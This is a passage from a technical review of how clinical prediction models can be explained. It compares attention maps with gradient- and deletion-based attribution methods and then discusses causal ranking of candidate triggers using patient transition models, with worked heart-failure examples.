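The correlation of 0.99 is weak evidence that the problem was solved, because a ranking that hardly distinguishes between variables is easy to reproduce. Kim and colleagues attribute the correlation to weights that were low and spread evenly over most variables. The sum of the squared weights was 0.01 in these models, compared with 0.008 for perfectly equal weights.

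This study can't establish that attention was unfaithful either. It compared the weights with how strongly each variable is associated with diabetes on its own, but didn't test whether removing glucose from the input changed the predictions. The data preparation may also have distorted the weights. The study scaled recorded values to between 0 and 1 but entered missing values as 99,999. Because these models multiply each value by its attention weight, one missing value could outweigh all the others.

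*Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* is more positive about attention over measurements, although it warns against reading weights as importance scores. It describes a network that estimates the depth of anaesthesia from brain waves. The network gave slow waves more weight when it predicted deeper anaesthesia, which matches what physiologists know about these drugs. This match is reassuring about the model, but as evidence that the weights explain its predictions, it has the same weakness as the physician's ratings of coding snippets.

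### Weighting attention by gradients

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, found that attention is an efficient and faithful basis for explanation "when leveraged properly". They preferred gradient-weighted attention, which Chefer, Gur and Wolf introduced in 2021.

Like the combined score that Eggen and colleagues tested on BERT, it multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight:

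$$\alpha_t \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha_t}.$$

The earlier example note, "Patient intubated, febrile", shows why gradient weighting might help. In that example, the gradient with respect to a word's weight is the word's score, so gradient weighting gives each word its true share of the logit. It ranks "intubated" first, whereas the raw weights ranked "patient" first. (The gradient treats each weight as if it could change alone, which the softmax does not allow.) In a transformer, the method applies gradient weighting to the attention heads in every layer and combines the results.

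Fan and colleagues used the diagnosis codes and laboratory results in MIMIC-IV, but not the notes, to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. They tested a recurrent network, the same network with an added attention layer, and a transformer. They ranked six attribution methods by multiplying comprehensiveness by one minus sufficiency, so a method had to do well on both to rank high.

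Gradient-weighted attention works only on networks with attention, so it applied to only six of the combinations of network and task. It beat integrated gradients in four of them and each of the other methods in at least five, and it ran about 15 times faster than integrated gradients. It did poorly on the transformer's predictions of length of stay, which were only 24% accurate, compared with 58% for the other two networks.

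Some well-known methods did surprisingly badly. LIME and DeepLIFT, a faster relative of integrated gradients, each did worse than random scores in three of nine comparisons. LIME used only 200 altered copies per patient, but more would have taken longer. Even at this setting, Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 predictions of death would take 64 hours with LIME and 300 with Kernel SHAP.

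The six methods did not include raw attention weights, so the study offers no support for the ordinary attention maps that most clinical papers show. Fan and colleagues also suggest adding attention layers to recurrent models to make them easier to interpret, because they say this does not harm the models' predictions. Their results roughly support this, but the F1 for ketoacidosis fell from 0.17 to 0.06 when they added the layer.

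### Finding the source of a sentence

Language models increasingly write clinical text, and a doctor checking an automatic summary wants to know where each statement came from. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, found that attention is good at identifying these sources. Their system, ClinTrace, uses the attention weights the model computes while writing the summary.

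For each word the model writes, ClinTrace averages the attention weights on the source document over all layers and heads. It then adds up these averages within each source sentence and treats the sentence with the largest total as the word's source. ClinTrace cites a source sentence for a summary sentence if it is the source of enough of the summary sentence's words.

Yan and colleagues tested this on 1,603 radiology reports, where the model wrote the short conclusion from the detailed findings, and on 1,405 online conversations between doctors and patients. They scored the citations by F1, with a maximum of 100:

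| Source of the citations | Qwen3-8B, radiology | Qwen3-8B, dialogue | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, radiology | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (ClinTrace) | 92 | 88 | 97 | 94 |
| The model's own citations on request | 29 | 34 | 33 | 42 |
| Random sentences | 27 | 31 | 28 | 30 |

Qwen3-8B is a general language model, and HuatuoGPT was further trained on medical data. When asked to cite their own sources, both did barely better than chance. That is surprisingly poor, and it may make the attention method look better by comparison. Even so, simply averaging attention weights gave an F1 above 90, which is striking after so many earlier failures.

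The correct citations came from another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, which read the source and the summary and decided which source sentences supported which statements. It had no access to the computation inside the model that wrote the summary. A high F1 therefore means that the cited sentence supports the statement. It doesn't show how the source text affected the model's output, which an explanation of a prediction has to describe.

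The two tasks also differ in how their outputs relate to the input text. A statement such as "small left pleural effusion" usually restates one sentence of the findings, so it makes sense that the attention weights would point to that sentence. A predicted risk of death of 0.80 doesn't restate any part of the record, and it may combine dozens of weak signals from all over it, some of which raise the risk and some of which lower it.

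Errors are also easier to catch in source tracing. A doctor who follows a wrong citation will see that the cited sentence doesn't support the summary. But a map that wrongly shades "intubated" as the reason for a high risk still looks right, because intubation is a good reason to expect a high risk whether or not the model used it. Even a correctly cited sentence may not have caused the model's output. If the effusion appears twice in the findings, deleting the cited sentence might not change the summary. Yan and colleagues describe their attributions as correlational, not causal.

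They also tried to use attention to detect statements that the source does not support, on the theory that attention spreads out when a model invents something. This worked less well, with an AUC of 0.77 for HuatuoGPT and 0.59 for Qwen3-8B. For each model, the team had picked the best of several ways to combine the word scores. A separate small model that compared the meaning of each statement with the source had AUCs of 0.76 and 0.70. For HuatuoGPT, withholding the lowest-scoring fifth of statements raised the share of supported statements from 61.7% to 72.6%.

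Even when ClinTrace found the right source for a statement by HuatuoGPT, the source fully supported the statement only 63% of the time. A doctor can use a correct citation to find the relevant source, but still has to read it to check whether it supports the statement.

### Hiding parts of a chest X-ray

In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) studied models that answer questions about chest X-rays, and tested whether the parts of the image with the most attention were the ones that mattered to the answer. They divided each image into a grid, typically 16 by 16, hid one patch at a time, and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer fell.

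Attention maps were practically useless for finding the X-ray patches that affected the models' answers, because the rank correlations between attention and the effect of hiding a patch were all close to zero. They were −0.10, −0.05 and −0.17 for three versions of MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, and −0.12 for the general model Qwen3-VL. On a second set of X-rays, the MedGemma versions had correlations of about 0.05 to 0.06.

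One model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.14. But it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so the image had almost no effect for attention to correlate with. An attention heatmap over an X-ray would wrongly suggest that the model had based its answer on the image.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also compared several methods with the size of the effect of hiding each patch, regardless of direction. Attention times gradient had correlations between −0.19 and −0.26 for the three MedGemma versions, and integrated gradients did no better. Since such different methods all failed, the test itself may be at fault. Hiding one small patch may change little if the neighbouring patches show the same abnormality, which is the redundancy problem again. The map of deletion effects still held some information about where the abnormality was. For the original MedGemma, 14.8% of the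 map's total lay inside the box that a radiologist had drawn around the abnormality, compared with 8.7% for attention.

These models read images, so the figures do not apply to notes. But the results show that a model can use attention, and even be trained on medical data, without its attention map highlighting what drives its answer.

### Learning how much each head counts

ClinTrace weights every attention head equally. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead use deletions to learn how much each head should count. Their example is a question about the shortest field goal in a report of an American football game. One head of the language model Phi-3.5-mini concentrated on the three distances that the answer mentions, while two others concentrated on apparently unrelated parts of the report. Averaging over all heads mixes the useful head's weights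 with those of the rest.

Their method, AT2, scores each part $i$ of the input as

$$A_i = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h} \, a_i^{(\ell, h)},$$

where $a_i^{(\ell,h)}$ is the attention weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ puts on part $i$, averaged over the words of the answer. A plain average of the heads is the special case in which every $\theta_{\ell h}$ is equal. To learn better values, the team deletes random parts of the input in a set of training examples, measures how far the probability of the model's answer falls, and fits the coefficients to predict those falls. After that, scoring a new text requires no deletions at all.

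Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that AT2 performs about as well as methods that make many deletions for every new text, with a fraction of the computation, even where plain averages of attention are quite inaccurate. Attention weights evidently contain much information about causal effects, but learning how to interpret that information requires real deletions.

Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, applied the same idea to regions of images. They measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random deletions. For one model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, their learned scores reached 0.72, slightly above the best of the slower methods, and were about 100 times faster to compute. Averaged attention reached 0.40, only 0.09 above random scores. Random scores presumably reached 0.31 because hiding more of an image does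 more damage, whichever regions are hidden.

Neither study used clinical records, and both tested their scores on the same kind of deletion that the scores were trained to predict. Kang and colleagues also trained only on examples that the model had answered correctly, whereas a doctor needs the explanation most when the model is wrong. The approach is still attractive for a hospital because LIME takes 45 minutes per discharge summary, which is too slow for daily use. The hospital would have to make deletions in a sample of its own notes and fit the coefficients to its own model. The resulting scores would estimate the effects of deletion, and they would have the same limits as any method that gives each phrase a single number.

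### Why the results differ

The favourable results for explaining predictions all come from scores that combine attention with something else, usually gradients, but the kind of gradient matters. AttInGrad, which worked, uses gradients computed all the way back to the words of the note. Edin and colleagues also tried multiplying the weights of their final attention layer by the gradients with respect to those weights, as in the formula above. This was no better than attention alone, with an F1 of 34.8 and a comprehensiveness of 0.77. Attention rollout, which combines the weights of all layers without gradients, was far worse, at 3.1 and 0.39.

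A likely reason is that attention maps leave out each vector's score, and that a vector may represent words other than its own. A gradient at the final layer corrects only the first problem. Gradients with respect to the words address both, and the method that performed best in the study by Fan and colleagues also works through all the layers. The X-ray results show that even this approach sometimes fails.

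How much an encoder mixes information from different words depends on its architecture. The simplest networks in Jain and colleagues' study do not mix it at all. In a transformer, the position where the mixed information ends up can change with every training run. If a simple encoder predicts as well as a complicated one, the simple encoder's attention map is safer to show.

The summarization task explains why a plain average of attention weights could succeed in ClinTrace. A finding copied into a summary can be traced to one sentence, and any sentence that supports the statement earns credit. Raw attention did moderately well on diagnosis coding, where a code often depends on a short phrase that names the disease. The evidence for raw attention is weakest for predictions of death or readmission, which draw on the whole record.

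None of these studies tested the all-layer version of gradient-weighted attention on clinical notes. The study that found it most faithful used codes and laboratory values, and the study with marked notes tested other combinations. A hospital could check the method on its own model with little effort by using masking scores like those of Edin and colleagues, though such scores also have flaws.

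## How does a model of patient transitions rank candidate triggers?

Masking a phrase shows how much a risk score depends on the wording of a note. But suppose a woman with heart failure is stable on Monday and struggling to breathe on Wednesday, and her doctor wants to know which event in between made her worse. A learned transition model predicts the next patient state from the current state and the events in between, so we can score each event by removing it, running the model again and measuring how much the prediction changes.

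This is the same kind of intervention as deleting "Vancomycin started" from a note, except that the candidate triggers are dated events and the output is a prediction about the patient at a later time.

### From notes to a ranking

The notes first have to be converted into a list of events, each with the time it happened. That time may differ from when someone wrote the event down, and the order of events may differ from their order in the text.

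The next step is to represent the patient state, which *Medical world models* (2026) describes as a compact representation inferred from observations that are often partial and noisy. A useful state keeps the information that future transitions depend on, which can include a lot of history. In *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026), some patients reached the same level of support by different routes, and their recovery over the next 24 hours differed by 6.7 percentage points. The learned model predicted a difference of 6.4 points, while models with a more compact state missed it completely. If the state omits that history, a ranking might attribute the effect of something older to a recent event.

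A state can also contain too much. In *EHRWorld* (2026), a simulator of hospital stays, the state consists of the time, the patient's demographics, all earlier events, and the diagnoses for the stay with the reasons for them. The diagnoses come from the discharge summary, which doctors write after the deterioration. That may suit a simulator, but it would make triggers harder to rank. If Monday's state already included "heart failure worsened by missed medication", the model could predict Wednesday's breathlessness without using Tuesday's events.

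The transition model then learns $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, E_t)$, the probability of each possible next state given the current state $s_t$ and the set of events $E_t$. *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model of this kind on MIMIC-IV and tested its forecasts. The model keeps clinical actions separate from the patient state, so one can change an action and hold the state fixed.

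People can also write the transitions by hand. In *Vital Trace* (2026), one rule raises the instability scores for circulation, kidneys and breathing when all three are abnormal. Such rules are easy to inspect, but they can't rank a trigger that nobody thought to include.

To score candidate $i$, one runs the model with all the recorded events, then removes or replaces that candidate and runs it again:

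$$\Delta_i = P(B \mid s_t, E_t) - P(B \mid s_t, E_t \setminus \{i\}),$$

where $B$ is the outcome of interest, such as deterioration. The candidate with the largest $\Delta_i$ ranks first. A negative value means that the event lowered the predicted risk.

To test a candidate trigger, the model has to start from a state before the event and predict forward one step at a time. If it starts from Tuesday evening's state, and that state already includes the weight the patient gained from retained fluid, removing the missed tablet may change nothing because the weight gain is still there. *Medical world models* warns that these simulated sequences, called rollouts, accumulate uncertainty and error.

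Later events are harder to handle because many are responses to earlier ones, like the troponin test ordered because of chest pain. One can keep the later events as recorded or predict what the doctors would have done without the earlier event, and the two choices can produce different rankings.

### Causal statements as candidates

Clinicians often write down what they think caused what. In *MIMICause*, Khetan, Rizvi and colleagues (2021) collected 2,714 examples from MIMIC-III discharge summaries and labelled the relation between two marked phrases in each. Eight labels cover four causal relations (cause, enable, prevent and hinder) in both directions, and a ninth covers everything else. The annotators found a causal relation in 1,923 examples.

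"Cause" means that the marked phrase is fully responsible for the effect, and "enable" means that it is partly responsible. One summary attributes a patient's seizures to "the combination of Ritalin and thalidomide". The label is "cause" if the marked phrase covers both drugs and "enable" if it covers only Ritalin. "Prevent" and "hinder" make the same distinction for helpful effects.

Some examples contain no causal word. In one, a patient taking Dilantin, an epilepsy drug, developed a rash and a fever, and the doctors switched him to another drug. The annotators had to infer from the whole passage that the summary links the rash to Dilantin.

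A system that extracts such relations could supply a short list of candidate triggers, each paired with the change it might explain. But the labels record what the writer believed. A summary that says a patient's anaemia is "Perhaps due to chemotherapy" gets the same kind of label as one that is certain. Khetan and colleagues state that establishing real-world causality is outside the scope of their work. The extraction instructions in *PubMedCausal* (2026), which covers biomedical text other than clinical notes, exclude hedged claims. For ranking triggers it seems better to keep them, since a doctor's guess is a reasonable candidate to examine.

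"Enable" also doesn't specify whether either drug was necessary or sufficient for the seizures. Khetan and colleagues write that stopping only one of the two drugs would not have stopped the seizures, but that doesn't follow, because stopping either would have been enough if the seizures required both. The sentence in the summary fits a patient for whom either drug was sufficient, each added some risk, or both were necessary. Telling these cases apart requires comparing what happens with one drug removed, which a transition model can at least estimate.

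Automatic extraction was not very accurate, although the three annotators agreed well (kappa was 0.72, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The best classifier, built on a version of BERT trained on clinical notes, had an F1 of 0.56 averaged over the nine labels, even though it received the two phrases already marked. Today's language models may do better.

The examples also cover less than a trigger list should. Every pair includes a drug or a detail of its prescription, so a fall that led to a bleed would not appear. The labels don't include dates, though Khetan and colleagues planned to add time order later.

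### A missed diuretic and a new painkiller

Suppose the notes on the woman with heart failure contain two candidates. On Tuesday she missed her diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid. The same day she started taking ibuprofen, a painkiller that can make the kidneys retain salt and water. An imaginary transition model gives these probabilities that she will deteriorate by Wednesday:

| Events on Tuesday | Probability of deterioration |
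|---|---|
| Missed diuretic and new painkiller (as recorded) | 0.60 |
| New painkiller only | 0.35 |
| Missed diuretic only | 0.45 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

Removing the missed diuretic dose means running the model as if she had taken the tablet. The probability then falls from 0.60 to 0.35, an effect of 0.25. Removing the painkiller instead lowers it from 0.60 to 0.45, an effect of 0.15, so the missed dose ranks first.

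These effects add up to 0.40, but removing both events lowers the probability by 0.50, because each event adds less risk when the other is already present. The missed dose adds 0.35 on its own and 0.25 on top of the painkiller. Its Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 0.30. The painkiller adds 0.25 on its own and 0.15 on top of the missed dose, so its Shapley value is 0.20. The two Shapley values add up to the full 0.50.

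A doctor who wants to know how much giving the tablet would have helped needs the 0.25. The Shapley values are more useful for dividing the whole increase between the two events. The remaining 0.10 is the risk the model assigns to a patient in her condition even without either event.

A doctor who avoided ibuprofen would probably have prescribed another painkiller, such as paracetamol, so replacing the drug in the model may be a more realistic comparison than deleting it.

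None of these figures is the probability that the missed dose made the difference for this particular woman. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, explain that transition probabilities are not enough to determine it. Suppose 100 patients like her all take the painkiller. According to the model, 60 would deteriorate if they missed the tablet and 35 if they took it. If those 35 are all among the 60, the missed dose made the difference for 25 of the 60, or 42%. But the four probabilities also allow a medically far-fetched case in which the 35 are entirely different people, who would deteriorate only if they took the tablet. The missed dose would then have made the difference for all 60.

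Tsirtsis and colleagues get a single answer by adding a structural causal model, which computes the next state from the current state, the action and unobserved noise. They find a counterfactual by keeping the noise at values that fit what happened and changing the action. Their version, the Gumbel-Max model, assumes that the outcome would have stayed the same unless the changed action made it less likely relative to the alternatives. In the example, this assumption gives 42%. The assumption is reasonable here, but records of what happened can't confirm it.

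One study used a model of patient transitions to search for a sequence of actions that differs from the recorded one in at most $k$ places and would have led to a better outcome, and applied this method to data from cognitive behavioural therapy. With $k = 1$, the search would pick out the single decision most worth changing, which is close to ranking triggers.

### Grit: the risk that remains under the best care

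A missed tablet may not matter much if someone notices the same evening. In *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why*, Fatemi and Gowda (2024) account for such later actions by defining the grit of an outcome as the minimum probability that it occurs, whatever actions people take from now on. In the video game Pong, which they use in their experiments, the grit of losing a point reaches 1 once the paddle can no longer reach the ball in time.

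Suppose the heart failure patient's chance of deteriorating under the best possible care was 5% before she missed the dose and 8% afterward. The grit rises by only 0.03, although the missed dose added 0.25 to her risk under ordinary care. Grit measures how much an event reduced the doctors' ability to prevent the outcome, so a mistake they could easily have corrected gets a low score.

Fatemi and Gowda learn grit through reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible. The system gets a reward of −1 if the outcome $B$ occurs and 0 otherwise. The best expected reward from a state $x$, written $V^*(x)$ and known as the optimal value function, is then the negative of the lowest achievable probability of $B$:

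$$\Gamma_B(x) = -V^*(x).$$

If the best treatment leaves an 8% chance of deterioration, $V^*$ is −0.08 and the grit $\Gamma_B$ is 0.08.

The next step is to divide a change in grit among the variables that make up the patient state. For variable $j$ the main part of the contribution is

$$g_j \approx \frac{1}{2} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \big( x_j(m+1) - x_j(m) \big) \left( \frac{\partial \Gamma_B}{\partial x_j}(m) + \frac{\partial \Gamma_B}{\partial x_j}(m+1) \right),$$

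where the sum runs over $M$ small steps during the event. Each term multiplies the change in the variable by the average slope of the grit. If the insulin under a patient's skin rises by 2 units in one step, and the slope is 0.10 at the start and 0.14 at the end, insulin contributes 0.24. The full formula has further terms for random fluctuations, and all the contributions add up to the expected change in grit. The calculation closely resembles integrated gradients, with the patient's own earlier state as the baseline.

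Event $A$ then counts as a cause of $B$ if it meets three conditions. It must end before $B$ begins. The expected grit must rise during $A$ and stay above its starting level until $B$ occurs. The variables that changed in $A$ must contribute positively and outweigh any opposing contributions from the other variables.

Fatemi and Gowda tested this on a simulator of type 1 diabetes that tracks blood glucose and 12 other signals. The outcome was blood glucose below 70 mg/dL, which is dangerously low, and the possible actions were taking insulin and eating. In one scenario, the simulated patient took insulin once, and glucose fell below the limit at simulator time 312. The grit had risen between times 180 and 181, and the whole rise came from insulin under the skin, so the method identified that insulin dose as the cause.

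The other scenario had several meals and doses. The grit rose at 180 and again at 510, but after the first rise it dropped back to its earlier level before glucose fell too low. This violated the second condition, so the method rejected the first dose and identified only the second. An attention map has no comparable way to rule out an event whose effect has worn off.

Both answers make medical sense, but two scenarios illustrate the method more than they test it. Fatemi and Gowda did not compare it with any other method, arguing that none could handle the problem. They also assume that the recorded variables contain the full state, which is fair for a simulator but optimistic for a hospital record. They estimated the value function by Monte Carlo learning, which in its basic form averages the outcomes that followed each state in the data. This average reflects the treatment patients actually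 received, so it can be higher than the minimum that defines grit.

Fatemi and Gowda prove that an event which merely accompanies the true cause gets no credit, but the proof concerns the true grit function. They acknowledge that a learned value function may violate such properties to some degree. The method also compares the patient before and after an event, so a contribution of 0.24 from insulin doesn't show what would have happened if the patient had skipped the dose.

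### Granger causality between events

Hospital records often show events at irregular times, with no regular series of states between them. Zhang, Panum and colleagues (2020), in *CAUSE*, work directly with such sequences and look for Granger causality. One type of event Granger-causes another if knowing when the first type occurred improves predictions of the second, given the history of all the other types. Missed diuretics would Granger-cause admissions for heart failure if they helped to predict those admissions beyond everything else on record. Zhang and colleagues call this a weaker notion of causality, based on predictability. (Vancomycin could Granger-cause death in this sense.)

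Their method first trains a neural network to predict the rate at which each type of event will occur. Adding up this rate over the interval until the next event gives the expected number of events of type $k$. Integrated gradients then divide that number among the past events. The baseline is a history with the same times but with the event types blanked out, so each score reflects what happened and not merely that something did. Finally, the method averages the scores over the whole dataset:

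$$Y_{k,k'} = \frac{\text{total contribution of type-}k' \text{ events to predictions of type } k}{\text{number of type-}k' \text{ events}}.$$

A positive $Y_{k,k'}$ means that events of type $k'$ tend to trigger events of type $k$, and a negative value means that they tend to prevent them. The blanked-out history never occurs in real data, so Zhang and colleagues add a training penalty that pushes its predicted rate towards zero.

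They compared CAUSE with a rival neural network, RPPN, that uses attention weights to measure influence, and with Hawkes models. In a Hawkes model, past events can only raise the rate of later ones, and their effects simply add up. In three simulated datasets the true influences were known. The fourth dataset recorded when phrases appeared on different websites, and links between the sites served as an approximate truth. The AUC here is the chance that a pair of event types with a real influence scores above a pair without one:

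| Data | CAUSE | Attention (RPPN) | Best Hawkes model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events that trigger others | 0.92 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Events that prevent others | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Events that act in pairs | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Phrases on websites | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

Attention did worse than CAUSE on all four datasets and no better than guessing on two. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because RPPN's weights can't be negative and because attention may misattribute predictions, as Jain and Wallace, and Serrano and Smith, had found. The two networks also differ in other ways, and CAUSE fitted the data better, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention. The low score on websites, where the ground truth is uncertain, suggests that real data are much harder than simulations.

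Zhang and colleagues mention health records as a use for their method but did not test it on any. In their table, they also evaluate scores averaged over many sequences. A doctor reviewing one patient would need the individual scores, which might be less accurate than the averages.

Liu (2024), in *Interpretable Neural Temporal Point Processes For Modelling Electronic Health Records*, applied a related model to medical events, including 75 types from MIMIC. The model learns a separate set of vectors for each type of event it predicts, so the influence of one type on another is part of the model and needs no separate attribution method. It predicted the next type of event in MIMIC slightly better than its closest competitor, with an F1 of 65.3 against 64.9. But Liu compared the learned influences with known ones only on simulated data. For one set of health records, the evidence was that the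 influences mostly agreed with human experience, which tests their plausibility.

### Which measurement moved the prediction?

*What went wrong and when?* (2020) introduces FIT, a method for models that update a prediction as new measurements arrive. FIT scores a measurement by how much of the latest change in the prediction it accounts for:

$$I_i(t) = \mathrm{KL}\big( p(y \mid X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{0:t-1}) \big) - \mathrm{KL}\big( p(y \mid X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{0:t-1}, x_{i,t}) \big).$$

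Here $X_{0:t}$ is every measurement up to time $t$, $x_{i,t}$ is the new value of measurement $i$, and KL is the measure of difference between distributions that Wiegreffe and Pinter used for attention weights. The first term is the total shift in the prediction since the previous step. The second term is the part of that shift still unexplained when measurement $i$ is the only new information.

Suppose the predicted risk of deterioration was 0.10 on Tuesday and is 0.60 on Wednesday, which makes the first term 0.75. If the model had been given only Wednesday's weight, it would have predicted 0.45. The second term is then 0.05, so weight scores 0.70. If it had been given only Wednesday's potassium level, it would have predicted 0.05. The second term is then 1.14, so potassium scores −0.39.

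To work out what the model would predict from weight alone, FIT has to fill in the other new measurements. A second model generates likely values for them from the patient's history, much as a transition model would, so the values are more realistic than zeros or blanks.

Potassium's negative score means it moved the prediction away from its final value. If a patient's predicted risk had instead fallen from 0.60 to 0.10, a measurement that explained the whole fall would get a positive score of 0.55. FIT can show which measurement mattered, but only the prediction itself shows whether the risk rose or fell.

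The paper compared FIT with other methods, including RETAIN's attention, on simulated data and on vital signs and laboratory values from MIMIC-III. FIT considers only changes within a single time step. If the missed tablet on Tuesday raises the predicted risk only on Wednesday, when the patient's weight goes up, FIT attributes the higher risk to the weight. FIT is therefore better at finding the first sign of a problem than at finding what triggered it.

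### A hidden event, or none

The methods above give every candidate its own score. In *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead assume that at most one event drove each change, and estimate the probability of each candidate and of there being no such event. Their model predicts prices on Kalshi and Polymarket, two markets where people bet on future events, rather than patient transitions. The candidate triggers are news reports from the preceding days.

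The hidden variable $Z_t$ is 0 for "no event" and $i$ for candidate $i$. The prediction combines the possibilities:

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, \mathcal{E}_t) = \sum_{i=0}^{m} P(Z_t = i \mid s_t, \mathcal{E}_t) \, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, e_t^i),$$

where $\mathcal{E}_t$ is the set of candidates. Once the next state is known, Bayes' rule gives the probability that each candidate was responsible. In the heart failure example, suppose that before Wednesday the probabilities are 0.5 for no event, 0.3 for the missed diuretic and 0.2 for the painkiller. The chances of deterioration with each of these alone are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.35. Multiplying gives 0.05, 0.135 and 0.07. Dividing each by their sum gives 20% for no event, 53% for the missed diuretic and 27% for the painkiller.

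These percentages measure something different from the Shapley values of 0.30 and 0.20. They rest on the assumption that only one event was responsible, so they can't represent two events that made the patient worse together. Yu and colleagues regard this assumption as a reasonable approximation for markets, where one obvious news story usually explains a large price change. It seems less suited to hospital patients, who often have several things go wrong at once.

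Yu and colleagues use a large language model instead of applying Bayes' rule directly. They show it the price before and after the change, along with the candidate reports, and ask which report explains the change. Its answers serve as training labels for two smaller models. One predicts the responsible event without seeing the outcome, and the other predicts the price change that an event would produce.

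On Kalshi, the trained system predicted the direction of the price change correctly 59% of the time, against 57% for the best competing method. On the cases where the large model had identified at least one relevant report, the trained system was right 85% of the time, against 77%. A forecaster could not know in advance which cases those would be, because the large model was given the outcome when it picked them.

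Good forecasts are only indirect evidence that the attributions are right, since nobody knows for certain why a price moved. Yu and colleagues describe a clear mistake in which the system attributed a sharp price drop, with a score of 0.75, to an article reporting that the cryptocurrency Ethereum was trading flat. The system often reused the same article for other Ethereum bets, whichever way their prices had moved. A clinical version might attribute every deterioration in a heart failure patient to whichever event mentions the heart.

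The "no event" answer also depended heavily on which language model supplied the labels. One model attributed 47.8% of price changes to a report, while a larger model attributed only 11.9% to one. A hospital would need to know which model was more accurate before relying on a "no event" answer to mean that nothing in the record explains a patient's deterioration.

In this system, "no event" means that the price stays the same, which is sensible for a market. But patients with heart failure can get worse without any new event, so a clinical version would have to allow the disease to progress on its own. Otherwise it would tend to attribute the ordinary course of the illness to some event.

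### What these methods add to an attention map

The treatment model in *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* highlights four phrases from nursing notes, including "increased vasopressor requirements", with an attention weight of 0.172, and "positive blood cultures", with 0.143. Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure. A rising need for them is a sign that a patient is already getting worse, and an infection may be the reason. The weights rank the sign above the possible reason and don't show which came first, so a doctor would have to work out the order and any causal link.

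The methods based on transitions and event sequences use dates, so they can exclude anything that happened after the deterioration. Most of them also give a direction of effect and compare the prediction with a specified alternative, though the alternatives differ:

| Method | Shows whether the event raised or lowered the risk | Comparison | How it can answer "none of these" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an event from a transition model | Yes | The same patient without the event | Every effect is close to zero |
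| Grit | Yes | The patient just before the event | No event meets the three conditions |
| CAUSE | Yes | The same history with event types blanked out | Every score is close to zero |
| FIT | No | The prediction one step earlier | Every score is close to zero |
| Hidden event | Yes | No change in the state | "No event" is the most likely option |

Attention weights can't give the answer in the last column, because they always sum to 1.

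These advantages concern the kind of answer a method can give and don't make the answer correct. Two searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that tests a ranking of candidate triggers over transitions learned from clinical notes, but the searches were narrow and such a study may exist. The nearest results cover only parts of the procedure. Khetan and colleagues measured how well a model extracts causal statements from notes, Lee and colleagues measured how well a transition model forecasts, and Fatemi and Gowda examined whether a ranking makes sense in a simulator. Combining the parts would also combine their errors, because a trigger that the extraction step misses can't appear in the ranking, however good the transition model is.

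## When does a ranking say something about the patient and not only about the model?

In the heart failure example, removing the missed diuretic dose lowered the transition model's predicted risk of deterioration by 0.25. The model learned from what doctors did and wrote down, not from experiments, so whether this change in its prediction is evidence that the tablet would have helped patients like her depends on how the records were produced.

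Suppose 1,000 patients have the same illness, half of them severely, and doctors prescribe a drug that has no effect at all:

| | Patients | Deteriorated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe, given the drug | 400 | 200 (50%) |
| Severe, not given it | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mild, given the drug | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Mild, not given it | 400 | 40 (10%) |

Of the 500 patients on the drug, 210 (42%) deteriorated, compared with 90 (18%) of the 500 not on it. A transition model can learn that the drug makes no difference if the patient state includes severity. Without severity, it can learn only the two overall rates. Deleting the drug from a patient's record then lowers the predicted risk by 0.24, so the drug ranks first in the list of triggers even though it has no effect.

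The training worked as intended, since 42% and 18% are the correct forecasts for someone who knows only whether a patient got the drug.

### Four conditions

Two of the conditions for a causal reading come from research on treatments, and they apply to other events too. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories*, review models of how diseases develop and define both. One is that the event and the outcome have no unrecorded common cause:

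$$Y^{a}_{t+1:T} \perp A_t \mid H_t.$$

Here $A_t$ is whether the event happened at time $t$, $H_t$ is the recorded history, and $Y^{a}_{t+1:T}$ is the patient's course if the event had been set to $a$. Among patients with the same recorded history, whether the event happened is then unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it. This holds if doctors decide entirely on recorded information, but fails if they act on an impression of frailty or a family's wishes that nobody recorded.

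The other condition is that comparable patients exist with and without the event:

$$P(A_t = a \mid H_t) > 0 \quad \text{for every } a.$$

Feng, Guo and colleagues give the example of a protocol under which a creatinine level above 3.0 always leads to dialysis, so the records can't show what would have happened to these patients without it. The model will still return a number if someone deletes the dialysis from a patient's record, but it has to extrapolate from patients who were less ill.

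Meeting one of these two conditions makes the other harder to meet. A more detailed history makes a hidden common cause less likely, but fewer patients share it. Ten yes-or-no details can divide the patients into up to 1,024 groups.

A transition model adds the condition that the patient state must contain everything that affects both the event and what follows. Training for accurate forecasts doesn't guarantee that the state retains severity, because treatments can partly serve as a proxy for it.

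Finally, the timing has to be right: the event must precede the change it might explain, and the starting state must precede the event.

### How notes break the conditions

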